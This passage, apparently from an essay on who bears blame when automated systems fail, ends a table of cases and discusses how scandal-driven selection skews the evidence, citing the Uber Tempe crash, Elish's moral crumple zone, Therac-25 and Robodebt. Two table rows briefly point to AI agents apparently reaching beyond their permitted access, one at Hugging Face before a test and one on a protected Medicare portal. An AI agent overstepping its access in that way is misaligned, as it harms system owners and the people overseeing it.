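| Reported targeting in Gaza | Commanders who set the pace and the accepted error rate; the officers who checked names | The officers who approved strikes, and their commanders | The army, from its critics | Not established |
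| Hugging Face | OpenAI, before the test began | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, in lost training time; other costs not established |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, and perhaps those who protected the portal | OpenAI for the agent, the Australian government for the portal | OpenAI | Not established |

Because these cases became known through scandals, they cannot show how often human oversight fails. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, so nobody knows on how many of those trips a driver looked at a phone without consequence or looked up in time to brake. The NTSB had to explain only the crash, but a researcher judging how well safety drivers work would need a fair sample of all the trips.

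The selection of cases also skews the evidence on who takes the blame. Journalists and scholars have little to write about when a company admits its mistake and pays promptly, so disputed cases are overrepresented. Elish chose her main examples because they illustrate the moral crumple zone, though she includes the Therac-25 as a counterexample. Nobody has counted how often the nearest operator takes the blame across such accidents.

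Small harms are probably missing for a different reason, which is that the people harmed may not contest them. The Tempe crash was recorded on video, and Robodebt had hundreds of thousands of victims, some of whom could afford to challenge their debts or found a lawyer who would. A family that loses a benefit for eleven weeks may never learn that software was involved. If they assume the agency is right and do not appeal, there is no case to study.
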